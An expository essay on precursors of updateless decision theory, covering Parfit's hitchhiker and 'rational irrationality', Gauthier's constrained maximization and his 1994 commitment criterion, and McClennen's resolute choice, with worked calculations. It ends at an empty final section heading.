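# Forerunners of updateless decision theory: Parfit's hitchhiker, Gauthier, McClennen and Drescher

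## Parfit's hitchhiker, and why Parfit thought paying irrational

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. One long-running dispute is about plans that are worth adopting but against the agent's interests to carry out. For example, someone promises a reward for a favour, receives the favour, and then has nothing further to gain by paying. Can it be rational to pay anyway, on the ground that it was worth being the kind of person who would? Derek Parfit, David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Gary Drescher all worked on this question, or closely related ones, before Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

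A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do after each observation the agent might make. *Updating* means revising one's probabilities in light of one's observations before evaluating one's options. An *ex ante* judgement comes before the agent learns which situation she is in, and an *ex post* judgement comes after. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In their usual forms, both have the agent update before choosing. According to UDT, even after an agent has made observations, she should act on the policy that is best by her prior probabilities, the ones she held before observing anything.

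### When the best policy and the best act come apart

For most decisions it makes no difference whether one judges ex ante or ex post. Suppose an agent will make one of several observations $x$ and then act. Write $\pi(x)$ for the act that policy $\pi$ assigns to $x$, $P(x)$ for the prior probability of the observation, and $U(x,\pi(x))$ for the expected value of that act once she has observed $x$. The ex ante value of the policy is

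$$V(\pi)=\sum_x P(x)\,U(x,\pi(x)).$$

Each observation contributes one term to the sum. If her choice after one observation changes neither the other terms nor any of the weights $P(x)$, then picking the best act after each observation maximizes every term, and therefore the whole sum. For example, suppose someone checks the forecast each morning and takes an umbrella if it predicts rain but leaves it at home if it predicts sun. Her separate choices add up to the policy she would have picked in advance.

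This fails when someone else predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. What she would do after observing $x$ can then change the probability of $x$, or what she gets after a different observation. The weights become $P(x\mid\pi)$, and a policy that gives something up after one observation may gain more by making a good observation more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, find the same division between theories. They defend functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They show that CDT, EDT and FDT all agree as long as the act itself causes whatever correlates with it, a condition that fails in cases with predictors.

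### The case in two versions

Parfit's example of a predicted choice takes up one paragraph of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in the second section of the first chapter. He imagines that his car breaks down while he is driving through a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He can't pay on the spot, so he has to promise to pay later.

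Unfortunately he cannot lie convincingly: a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls *never self-denying*, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He therefore knows that he would break the promise, and the stranger can tell. He spends the night in the desert. Had he been trustworthy, with a settled tendency to keep promises even at a cost, he would have got his lift. (A settled tendency of this sort, which other people may be able to detect, is a *disposition*.)

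Parfit argues that the stranded man cannot simply decide at the roadside to keep his word, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man does decide to keep it, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. So he needs a different disposition to get out of his predicament, which is what the example was meant to show.

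Later writers raised the stakes. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a traveller about to die of thirst and a driver who reads faces extremely well and wants $100 from a cash machine in town. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the fee is $1,000, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

Those figures are enough to price both policies, given one further assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver's accuracy at detecting lies but leave open how often she mistakes an honest "yes" for a lie. Suppose she misreads honest payers 1% of the time too. Then:

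- Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- Refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

Paying is better ex ante by $979,010. If the driver never misread an honest payer, the policy of paying would cost only the $1,000 fee. Paying would still be better if the driver were much less perceptive. With errors equally likely in both directions, her accuracy only has to exceed about 50.03%.

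Once they reach the city, the traveller is alive and the driver can't take back the ride. Paying now costs the traveller $1,000, and a follower of CDT sees no other effect of paying that would be worth the money. A follower of EDT already knows that he has arrived, so he would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer. Both would refuse, and both can foresee this in the desert, and the driver leaves them there to die.

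The policy changes a weight in the sum above. A payer reaches the city with probability 0.99 and a refuser with probability 0.01. A traveller who deliberates in the city takes his arrival as given, so he ignores the difference between those probabilities.

An enforceable contract would rescue either of them. That would be *binding*, which means arranging in advance to carry out a plan so that the later choice is no longer open. The dispute is about a traveller who has reached the cash machine without a contract and is free to walk away.

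### Rational irrationality

People who use the case today often treat it as an argument for paying, and often leave out Parfit's own conclusion. For instance, the LessWrong wiki's entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2022) reproduces Yudkowsky's version and explains why a follower of FDT pays, but does not mention what Parfit concluded.

Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, which he abbreviates to S. Its central claim is that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. S therefore implies that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, and that the supremely rational disposition is never to be self-denying. Paying the driver is irrational on S because it is worse for the man who pays.

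Yet the man would have been better off if he had been someone who pays. Parfit calls S *indirectly individually self-defeating* in such cases, meaning that a person who tries to achieve the aims S gives him achieves them less well on the whole. Parfit excludes cases where people merely bungle their attempts. The hitchhiker's case qualifies because he never miscalculates, and his trouble comes entirely from the kind of person he is.

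Parfit denies that S refutes itself, because S does not require anyone to be never self-denying. If another disposition would make a person's life go better and he is able to acquire it, then on S it is irrational for him not to. A man who could have made himself trustworthy but didn't has gone against S, so the bad result is no objection to it. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after ignoring his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, for which nobody should criticise the doctor. He also allows that S might imply that everyone should stop believing S, but S could still be true if nobody believed it.

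So on S it is rational to become trustworthy, but irrational to do some of the things that trustworthy people do. Parfit accepts both claims and calls the combination "rational irrationality". His fullest illustration is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared less, and then the work would bore her and she would be even less happy. Assuming that happiness is what matters for her interests, Kate acts irrationally when she overworks, but she is not herself irrational, because it would be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that drives her. Similarly, a hitchhiker who has made himself trustworthy acts irrationally when he pays, but is not himself irrational.

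Parfit thinks paying can be irrational even if the agent's disposition meant he was always going to pay. One might object that an act can't be irrational if the agent could not have done otherwise. Parfit replies that, in the relevant sense, the agent could have done otherwise if this would have been possible had his desires and dispositions been different. Without that reading of "could", anyone who believed that desires and dispositions determine all acts would have to conclude that nobody ever acts irrationally.

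### Two principles and the cases against them

All this assumes that S is the standard for judging the act. A defender of paying can reject that standard and hold that an act is rational if the disposition or belief behind it is rational. Parfit states several principles that would support this view and argues against them using examples.

The principle he labels G1 says that if it is rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational for him to cause himself to lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it.

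Parfit argues against G1 with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he has the gold within five minutes. The police need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. Giving in is dangerous because the robber may kill the family to stop them from reporting his getaway car. Ignoring the threat is also dangerous. The man therefore drinks a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He reels about the room, declares that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them, and begs for more when he is tortured. Threats cannot influence someone in this state, so the robber can only flee.

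Taking the drug was rational, and ending its effects while the robber was still in the house would have been irrational, so both conditions of G1 hold. But what the man does under the drug is still crazy, so Parfit rejects G1.

Gauthier objected that the man's raving convinces the robber. In that case the crazy acts benefit the man and are rational on anybody's view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, responded by changing the case to remove the benefit. The robber now watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards, such as burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, has any good effect.

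The repaired case seems to be a good counterexample to G1, but it is a weaker objection to paying the driver. The robber responds to the drug, and burning the manuscripts contributes nothing. A policy of taking the drug and burning nothing would be better still, if the man could follow it, so an ex ante judgement does not favour the burning either. The driver, by contrast, responds to what the traveller will do in the city, so he cannot plan to take the ride and keep the money, except by hoping for the 1% of cases in which she misjudges him.

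According to G2, if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that a way of acting is rational, then it is rational for him to act in that way. The case against G2 comes closer to the hitchhiker. In his notes, Parfit cites Gauthier's article "Reason and Maximization" (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 1975), and he later confirmed that this was the argument he had tried to refute. Very roughly, Gauthier's thought was that if self-interest favours believing that one should keep promises even when doing so makes one worse off, that belief is justified.

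Parfit credits his answer to Shelly Kagan. If S is true, the belief that costly promises are rational to keep is false, because it contradicts S. If S is false, it hardly matters which beliefs S favours. A false theory might imply that people should make themselves believe the Earth is flat, but that would not be evidence that it is.

Parfit tells a story for readers who remain unconvinced. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. He forces the other to work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave then visibly turns himself into a threat-ignorer and makes himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Threatening him is now pointless, so the slavery ends. Parfit grants that the slave's change is rational, since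 the benefit is great and almost certain and the risk is small.

In Parfit's sequel, How I End My Slavery, both men have bad luck. The former master forgets for a moment whom he is dealing with and demands a coconut, threatening to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The other man knows the threat is real, but he acts on his new belief and refuses, and the bomb goes off. Parfit judges the refusal irrational, because the man knew it would be "disastrous for me and better for no one". The belief was rational to acquire but false all along, so G2 fails.

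Once the threat arrives, the belief is no longer useful, and S no longer supports holding it. The view might therefore be rescued by saying that an act is rational as long as the belief behind it is *still* worth having. Parfit points out in an endnote that this would not make it rational to keep promises. When a promise falls due and breaking it would be better for the person who made it, as it would be for the hitchhiker in the city, S stops supporting the belief in promise-keeping too.

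The refusal in the coconut case has the same kind of ex ante support as paying the driver. Ignoring threats was the best policy available, and its expected value already allowed for a small chance of this accident. (Parfit later stipulated that no qualified policy, such as ignoring threats except when disaster looms, would have been as good.) Someone who judges ex ante can therefore say that the man was right to refuse and was unlucky. Parfit calls him irrational, judging the act by what the man knows when he performs it. Many readers will side with Parfit, and their reaction counts against the ex ante standard but does not refute it, since a defender of that standard would dispute Parfit's verdict on this case.

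The two stories also differ in that the hitchhiker's disposition has just saved his life, while the islander's is about to end his. In 2001 Parfit removed this difference too. In his revised case, the islander would have died some time ago had he not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has now landed, so handing over the coconut leads to freedom. Parfit sees no reason why a man should die out of loyalty to a disposition that once saved him. He concedes that the corresponding view about promises has some appeal, since people who have gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay true to that disposition when it becomes a burden.

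In calling it irrational to pay, Parfit therefore claims only that the advantage of being trustworthy cannot be a ground for thinking it rational to keep a costly promise. He allows that there may be other grounds, and he never rests his case on S being true (he raises objections to it later in the book).

### The two ingredients of updateless choice

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the advantage does settle the matter. They discuss Drescher's transparent boxes, a problem they regard as equivalent to the hitchhiker, and argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. This claim resembles G1 and G2 but is harder to refute than either. The man with the drug is not a counterexample, because he would have bound himself to leave his manuscripts alone if given the chance. The islander is a better counterexample, since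 he would have bound himself to ignore threats.

An agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act must depart from CDT in two ways. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the two in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A causal graph has arrows running from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph also gives each variable a second variable, which represents whatever fixes the first one's probabilities. For the agent's decision $D$, this second variable is her decision rule, $\tilde D$. A prediction can depend on her rule even when her act comes too late to influence the prediction.

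A follower of CDT who has observed $o$ evaluates an act $d$ by

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d),\; Obs=o],$$

the expected value of setting the act to $d$, given what she has seen. An agent who follows the updateless version of CDT evaluates a rule $\tilde d$ by

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)].$$

She now evaluates the rule instead of the act, and she no longer conditions on her observation. MacDermott and colleagues argue that she needs to make both changes.

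The hitchhiker pays only if he both evaluates rules and leaves his arrival in the city out of the calculation. Suppose he evaluates rules but still conditions on being in the city. He already has the ride under every rule, so paying is worth −$1,000, refusing is worth $0, and he refuses. Suppose instead that he leaves out his arrival but evaluates only the act, by its effects. The act has no influence on the driver's earlier judgement, so the probability $p$ he gives to having got the ride is the same whether or not he pays. Paying therefore lowers his expected value by $p$ × $1,000, and he refuses again. When he evaluates the rule and also leaves out his arrival, he again compares −$10,990 with −$990,000, and he pays.

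## Gauthier's constrained maximization

Parfit held that it can be rational to become trustworthy and yet irrational to do what trustworthy people do. Gauthier thought a theory of rationality with this result should be revised. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that people who care only about their own aims have reason to keep fair agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. He hoped to base a good part of morality on this argument.

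### Why maximizers do badly

Gauthier starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two people make an agreement and then choose separately whether to keep it (cooperate) or break it (defect). If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each gets $u''$ if both cooperate and $u'$ if both defect, where $1>u''>u'>0$.

Defecting yields more utility whatever the other person does. A *straightforward maximizer*, who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, therefore defects, and anyone who knows this has no reason to make an agreement with him. Two straightforward maximizers each get $u'$ when they could have had $u''$.

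A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided the terms are roughly fair, and otherwise maximizes like anyone else. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) points out that a constrained maximizer compares what she expects from cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated, and ignores the fact that defecting would bring her more still. Suppose that she gets $u'=1/3$ if nobody cooperates and $u''=2/3$ if both do, and that she thinks the other person will cooperate with probability $x$. Cooperating is then worth $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ to her, which is more than 1/3 if $x$ is above one half. Defecting would be worth $\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}x$, which is more at every value of $x$, but she still cooperates when $x$ is above one half.

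The argument for being a constrained maximizer is simplest if everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. A straightforward maximizer gets $u'$ from every encounter, because constrained maximizers see his disposition and defect. A constrained maximizer gets $u''$ when she meets another constrained maximizer and $u'$ otherwise, for an average of $ru''+(1-r)u'$. This is more than $u'$ as long as there are other constrained maximizers to meet.

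Even here, two constrained maximizers might both fail to cooperate. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, but knowing this about each other doesn't give either of them that expectation. Mintoff objects that it would be circular to fix this by defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers. He discusses a repair by Richmond Campbell, which defines a constrained maximizer as someone who would repay cooperation if she moved second and who cooperates with others who would do the same.

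Gauthier also compares only two dispositions. A person who exploited unconditional cooperators but otherwise behaved like a constrained maximizer might do better than either.

### When people can only partly read each other

Real people are at best *translucent*, as Gauthier puts it: others can often tell how they are disposed, but not always. His main argument is about them, and it needs two more quantities:

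- $p$ is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- $q$ is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for one of her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her.

In every other encounter both people defect and get $u'$. Everyone can therefore count on $u'$, plus or minus whatever the special cases bring.

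A constrained maximizer cooperates successfully with probability $rp$ and gains $u''-u'$ when she does. With probability $(1-r)q$ she meets someone who exploits her, and loses $u'$. Her expected utility is

$$u'+rp(u''-u')-(1-r)qu'.$$

A straightforward maximizer finds a victim with probability $rq$ and gains $1-u'$, so he expects

$$u'+rq(1-u').$$

She does better than he does if $rp(u''-u')>rq(1-u')+(1-r)qu'$. Dividing both sides by $rq(u''-u')$ gives Gauthier's condition:

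$$\frac{p}{q}>\frac{1-u'}{u''-u'}+\frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}.$$

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximizers lose to exploiters, and it grows as exploiters become more common.

With $u'=1/3$ and $u''=2/3$, the right-hand side is $2+(1-r)/r$. If half the population are constrained maximizers, $p/q$ must exceed 3. For example, if $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, a constrained maximizer expects about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer 0.43. The required ratio rises to 11 if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and falls to about 2.1 if nine tenths are.

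Whether constrained maximization benefits someone depends on how well people read each other and on what dispositions the others have. Gauthier treats other people's dispositions as fixed while one person chooses hers. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if her choice affects theirs. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and not for two rational actors both choosing their dispositions. In the inequality, the required ratio grows without limit as $r$ approaches 0, so in a population of straightforward maximizers who sometimes recognize and exploit a constrained maximizer, nobody gains by being the first to change.

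### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the inequality holds and a person does better as a constrained maximizer. Her partner has now cooperated, and she could defect without penalty. Why is it still rational for her to cooperate?

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls the premise Gauthier needs the Inheritance Principle: if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices they produce. It closely resembles Parfit's G1. Darwall traces the dispute to different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life go as well as possible, and measures acts and dispositions against it separately, so there is no reason to expect the best dispositions to produce only the best acts. A utilitarian can likewise think that a good person would be disposed to do some things that are wrong. The principle makes more sense if one starts with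 an ideal of the rational person and defines a rational act as what such a person would do. But Gauthier arrives at his ideal by asking which dispositions are advantageous, and Darwall thinks this threatens to undermine his attack on the view that acts should be advantageous too.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constrained maximizer's disposition to cooperate could be. It might be a mechanism, like a compulsion induced by hypnosis. She would then cooperate whatever she preferred at the time, and it is hard to see such an act as voluntary or rational. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Cooperating is then rational, but only because it is what she now most wants, so nothing constrains her. Gauthier wanted the act to be both rational and constrained. MacIntosh favours the new preference, but that makes the hitchhiker's case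 easy, because any follower of CDT would pay if he had come to care enough about paying.

MacIntosh has another objection, about timing. A constrained maximizer benefits from being disposed to cooperate while her partner is deciding what to do. Once he has cooperated, she would do better to become a straightforward maximizer. If an act is rational because it follows from the disposition it is now rational to adopt, she should defect. One could reply that only a permanent disposition would have persuaded her partner to cooperate. MacIntosh agrees that this is a reason to want a permanent one at the start, but thinks it shows only that it was rational for her to make herself act irrationally later.

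Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, defends Gauthier without relying on the Inheritance Principle. Dean separates a theory's aim from the policy it prescribes, and asks which policy best serves the aim. Dean thinks it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because the situation has arrived. This is very close to judging ex ante, and Dean finds hints of the same approach in Gauthier's 1989 paper on Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about a predictor. Dean's argument meets the objection about timing, but Parfit would still ask why the policy's merits should settle whether the act is rational.

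Dean also replies to Kagan, who argued that a theory of rationality can't support a rival theory by recommending belief in it. Straightforward maximization and constrained maximization give the same advice when nobody else's choice responds to one's own. If choosing a policy is such a case, straightforward maximization can be right about that choice even though constrained maximization is the correct theory overall. The reply assumes that people can choose their dispositions while everyone else's stay fixed, which Sobel and Franssen question.

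Sobel also rejects an earlier step, the claim that a disposition is rational just because having it maximizes utility. He takes the same view of preferences. Someone might be sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it. Her desire for wealth would be a handicap, but it could still be rational if it would survive full reflection on what wealth is and makes possible. If Sobel is right, the inequality shows at most which disposition yields more utility.

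In a more recent example from the debate, an eccentric man offers ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button. Pressing it gives a person the disposition, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" The money is well worth it. Later, at home, a roommate solves a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. Tearing out hair now looks pointless, though the disposition to do it was rational to acquire. A defender of ex ante judgement can answer that the man paid only for pressing the button and did not care what happened afterwards, so none of the money was for tearing out hair.

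The example is more awkward for Gauthier if the person at home turned the offer down, or never received one. It would still have been rational for her to press the button. If that were enough to make tearing out her hair rational, everyone should do it, since there is always some possible offer that would have made the disposition worth acquiring. Gauthier can't avoid this by requiring an actual commitment, because his morality consists of terms that people *would* have accepted in a bargain that never took place. He later said that keeping to those terms brings society as close as it can come to a voluntary association, but someone who cares only about her own aims need not want that.

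He therefore has to explain why this imaginary standpoint counts and others don't. The hitchhiker story includes an earlier standpoint, in the desert before the driver has decided. But in ordinary life, people already know a great deal about their situation by the time they make decisions, and there is no obvious earlier point to go back to. The same question arises in updateless decision theory about which prior to use.

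### The 1994 criterion

Gauthier's early view covered threats as well as promises. In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate because this makes an attack less likely, then it is rational to retaliate if the attack comes anyway. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew this defence of retaliation and proposed a new test.

The test applies when an agent has done something that she could not have done while intending the act she is now considering. She could not have sincerely assured the driver that she would pay while intending not to, so refusing is incompatible with her assurance. Buying a plane ticket doesn't commit her in this way, since she could buy one with no intention of flying. At the time of action, she uses everything she then knows to form two expectations:

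- $E_1$ is how well her life will go if she does the best act that is compatible with her commitment.
- $E_2$ is how well her life would have gone if she had made no commitment, neither this one nor any alternative to it, and had then acted as well as she could.

If $E_1\geq E_2$, she should do the best act compatible with her commitment. If $E_1<E_2$, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do the best of all the acts open to her. Gauthier first states the idea only for assurances, and there he requires that honouring one leave her *better* off than giving none. In the general version he writes "at least as great", so she should keep the commitment if the two are equal.

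Once in the city, the hitchhiker compares losing $1,000 with having died in the desert, so he pays. He should pay even if he could have made a better deal. Similarly, someone who offers $100 for an object that is worth $100 to her should pay even if the owner would have taken $50, because she is no worse off than if she had made no offer. But someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise, because she would have done better to promise nothing.

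The conclusion is different for threats that fail. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop, and the other threatens to let the lane decay if he does, though she would rather maintain it alone than lose it. He stops anyway. If she carries out her threat, she has no lane. If she had never made it, she would be maintaining the lane by herself, which is better. So $E_1<E_2$, and she should not carry it out. If she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat, because on Gauthier's view a rational agent can't intend to do what she expects to have no reason to do.

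Gauthier argues that threats and promises should be treated differently because an agent whose threat fails learns that she was wrong to think making it was her best course. A promiser who has received the help she wanted learns no such thing. The criterion therefore lets an agent update on how her plan turned out, which an ex ante judgement would not.

Gauthier uses a gamble to show that this has a drawback even for promises. A neighbour will help a farmer only if she unconditionally promises to help in return. If she makes and keeps the promise, she has an 80% chance of a result worth 8 to her and a 20% chance of one worth 0, for an expected value of 6.4. Without his help she gets 5. Her best policy ex ante is to promise and keep the promise whatever happens. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with 0 when she could have had 5 by promising nothing, so under the criterion she should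 break it. She could sincerely promise to help only if she is lucky, which isn't enough for the neighbour, so she ends up with 5.

Gauthier can still justify carrying out some failed threats by applying the test to whole policies. A firm might threaten to retaliate whenever competitors cut their prices. Carrying out one failed threat may cost the firm more than that threat was worth, but retaliation is still rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without any such policy. This doesn't extend to what he calls an apocalyptic threat, where the agent would lose more by carrying it out than the policy could ever gain. No rational agent can sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail.

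In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh considers this a poor trade-off. A leader who wants above all to avoid mass harm could almost certainly prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, but she is unable to form that intention. She avoids a small risk of the worst outcome by accepting a near-certain attack. MacIntosh thinks she should first change what she cares about, so that retaliating would serve her new aims. He also thinks his objection about timing still applies, since once a promise has brought its benefit, the agent would be better off intending to break it.

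Parfit's threat-ignorer is a harder case for the criterion. In the original story, the islander would have been a slave if he had not learned to ignore threats. If slavery is better than the brief freedom that ends with the bomb, then $E_1<E_2$ and he may hand over the coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier had once accepted that the islander should refuse and die, and changed his view partly to avoid this conclusion.

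In the revised story, the disposition once saved the islander's life, so even if he refuses now, he will have lived slightly longer than he would have without it. So $E_1>E_2$, and by the criterion he should refuse even though rescuers have landed. The hitchhiker likewise pays because his commitment has left him better off than he would have been without one. The criterion does not depend on how small the islander's gain is, or on how much he could still save by giving in.

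## McClennen's resolute choice and the debate on binding

Gauthier's 1994 criterion lets an agent drop a plan that has left her worse off than she would have been without one. Edward McClennen defended a stronger commitment to plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that it can be rational for an agent to settle on a plan and carry it out even when she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. His main examples involve no promises, threats or predictions of what the agent will do.

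### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists came to the problem by studying changing tastes. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces it to Robert Strotz's 1956 description of a consumer who makes the best spending plan she can and later departs from it, although everything has gone as she expected. In a simpler example that Peter Hammond gave in 1976, someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it harms her. Her second choice is never to start, and her last is to become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to go on.

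A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and reconsiders at every step, so she starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and rules out any plan she would abandon, so she never starts. McClennen added the *resolute* chooser, who takes the drug and then stops as planned, even though by then she would rather continue.

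The same conflict can arise without any change in taste. Suppose an agent has an 89% chance of getting nothing and an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At the start, the plan to gamble offers a 10% chance of $5 million, and the plan to take the sure million offers an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million. But suppose that if she reaches the choice, she will want the sure million.

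Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the plan to gamble is better at the start when

$$0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})>0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}),$$

and the gamble is better on arrival when

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\,u(\$5\text{m})>u(\$1\text{m}).$$

Multiplying the second inequality by 0.11 gives the first.

The economist Maurice Allais made preferences of this kind famous. His full example includes a second version in which the 89% branch pays $1 million instead of nothing, and most people then prefer the safe plan, which makes the million certain. Lotito credits Howard Raiffa with showing in 1968 that an agent with both of these common preferences can fail to follow her plan when the choice comes in two stages. Suppose her choice on arrival doesn't depend on what the other branch would have paid. If she takes the sure million, she departs from her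 plan in the first version, and if she gambles, she departs from it in the second.

In the first version, the naive chooser plans to gamble but takes the million when she reaches the choice. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and never plans to gamble, so she too has an 11% chance of $1 million. The resolute chooser gambles as planned.

Suppose that, before the lottery, someone offers to lock in the gamble for a small fee. The naive chooser sees no need to pay. The sophisticated chooser pays, because even after the fee she prefers the gamble to the 11% chance of a million, while the resolute chooser gets the same gamble without paying.

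### Why McClennen gives up separability

Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three principles that McClennen used to analyse such cases:

- *Dynamic consistency*: at each later point, the agent chooses what her original plan prescribed for that point.
- *Separability*: she makes each later choice as if the sequence began there.
- *Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence*: she aims at the same outcome whether she settles everything in one choice or makes several choices in turn.

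An agent who satisfies all three cannot have the Allais preferences. The coincidence principle requires a single choice between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million to match the plan she adopts in the tree. Dynamic consistency requires that plan to match what she does when she reaches the later choice. Separability requires what she does there to match what she would do if someone offered her the sure million or the gamble on its own. That offer does not involve the 89% branch, so her preference between the plans must be the same whether that branch pays nothing or a million.

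This is an instance of the *independence axiom*, the principle that changing something two options share should not change which of them one prefers. Together with more technical assumptions about ordering and continuity, the axiom yields expected utility theory. Hammond used a closely related argument to defend expected utility. McClennen accepted that the principles lead to expected utility theory, but he rejected one of them, separability.

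Anyone with the Allais preferences has to break one of the three principles. The naive chooser breaks dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser breaks the coincidence principle, since she would pick the 10% chance of $5 million in a single choice but doesn't plan for it in the decision tree. The resolute chooser breaks separability, since she gambles at the later choice only because she had planned to.

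McClennen prefers to break separability because the resolute chooser does better. In the version with the fee, the sophisticated chooser ends up with the same gamble as the resolute chooser, minus the fee, so she is worse off however the lottery turns out.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) gives an example in which nobody sells a commitment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and the agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. If she goes "up", she tosses a coin. She can then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails and receive a small bonus, win or lose, or she can bet on red without a bonus. If she goes "down", she must bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, for half the bonus.

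Before the toss, the plan of betting on black after heads and yellow after tails has a known one-third chance of winning, because the coin evens out the unknown proportions. She would therefore like to go up and follow it. But after the toss she would be betting on a single colour at unknown odds, and would switch to red. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and goes down. She always ends up with half a bonus less than if she had gone up and stuck to the plan.

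McClennen described resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement" between the agent's present self and her future selves. According to Verbeek, he claimed it was superior only when the earlier and later selves can agree on which outcome is best. By that standard, the simple Allais tree is a poor case for resoluteness, because the later self wants the sure million and would only be giving it up by cooperating. The version with the fee is a better case, because both selves prefer the gamble without the fee to the gamble with it. Even there, the later self could gain by breaking the arrangement once the lottery is over, as a person might gain by breaking an agreement with someone else.

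Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate at all, since game theory predicts sophisticated choice if each looks after itself. He suggests that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other, which should make cooperation easier than between strangers.

### McClennen and Gauthier

McClennen had already applied this idea to Gauthier's constrained maximization. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988), he agreed that rational people who know each other to be rational would cooperate, each in her own interest. But he thought it misleading to call such a person constrained, because on his account a rational agent never acts against her preferences, at the time of choice, among the available acts. She prefers to cooperate, even though she would rank the outcome of defecting higher if she considered the outcomes separately from the agreement.

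This resembles the new preference for cooperating that MacIntosh offered as one reading of Gauthier. But McClennen thinks that the agent's ranking of her acts changes while her ranking of the outcomes, considered on their own, stays the same. He knew that most theorists regard preferences that shift with context as a defect, but he answered that such preferences are sometimes useful, and hence rational. Parfit would object to inferring that they are rational because they are useful, for the same reason that he rejected G1 and G2.

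Gauthier replied in a 1997 article, "Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation: A Critique and a Defense". He and McClennen differed over how to describe the agent, but Verbeek treats them as allies on a more basic point, since both defend their way of choosing by arguing that people who follow it do better.

### Resolute and updateless agents

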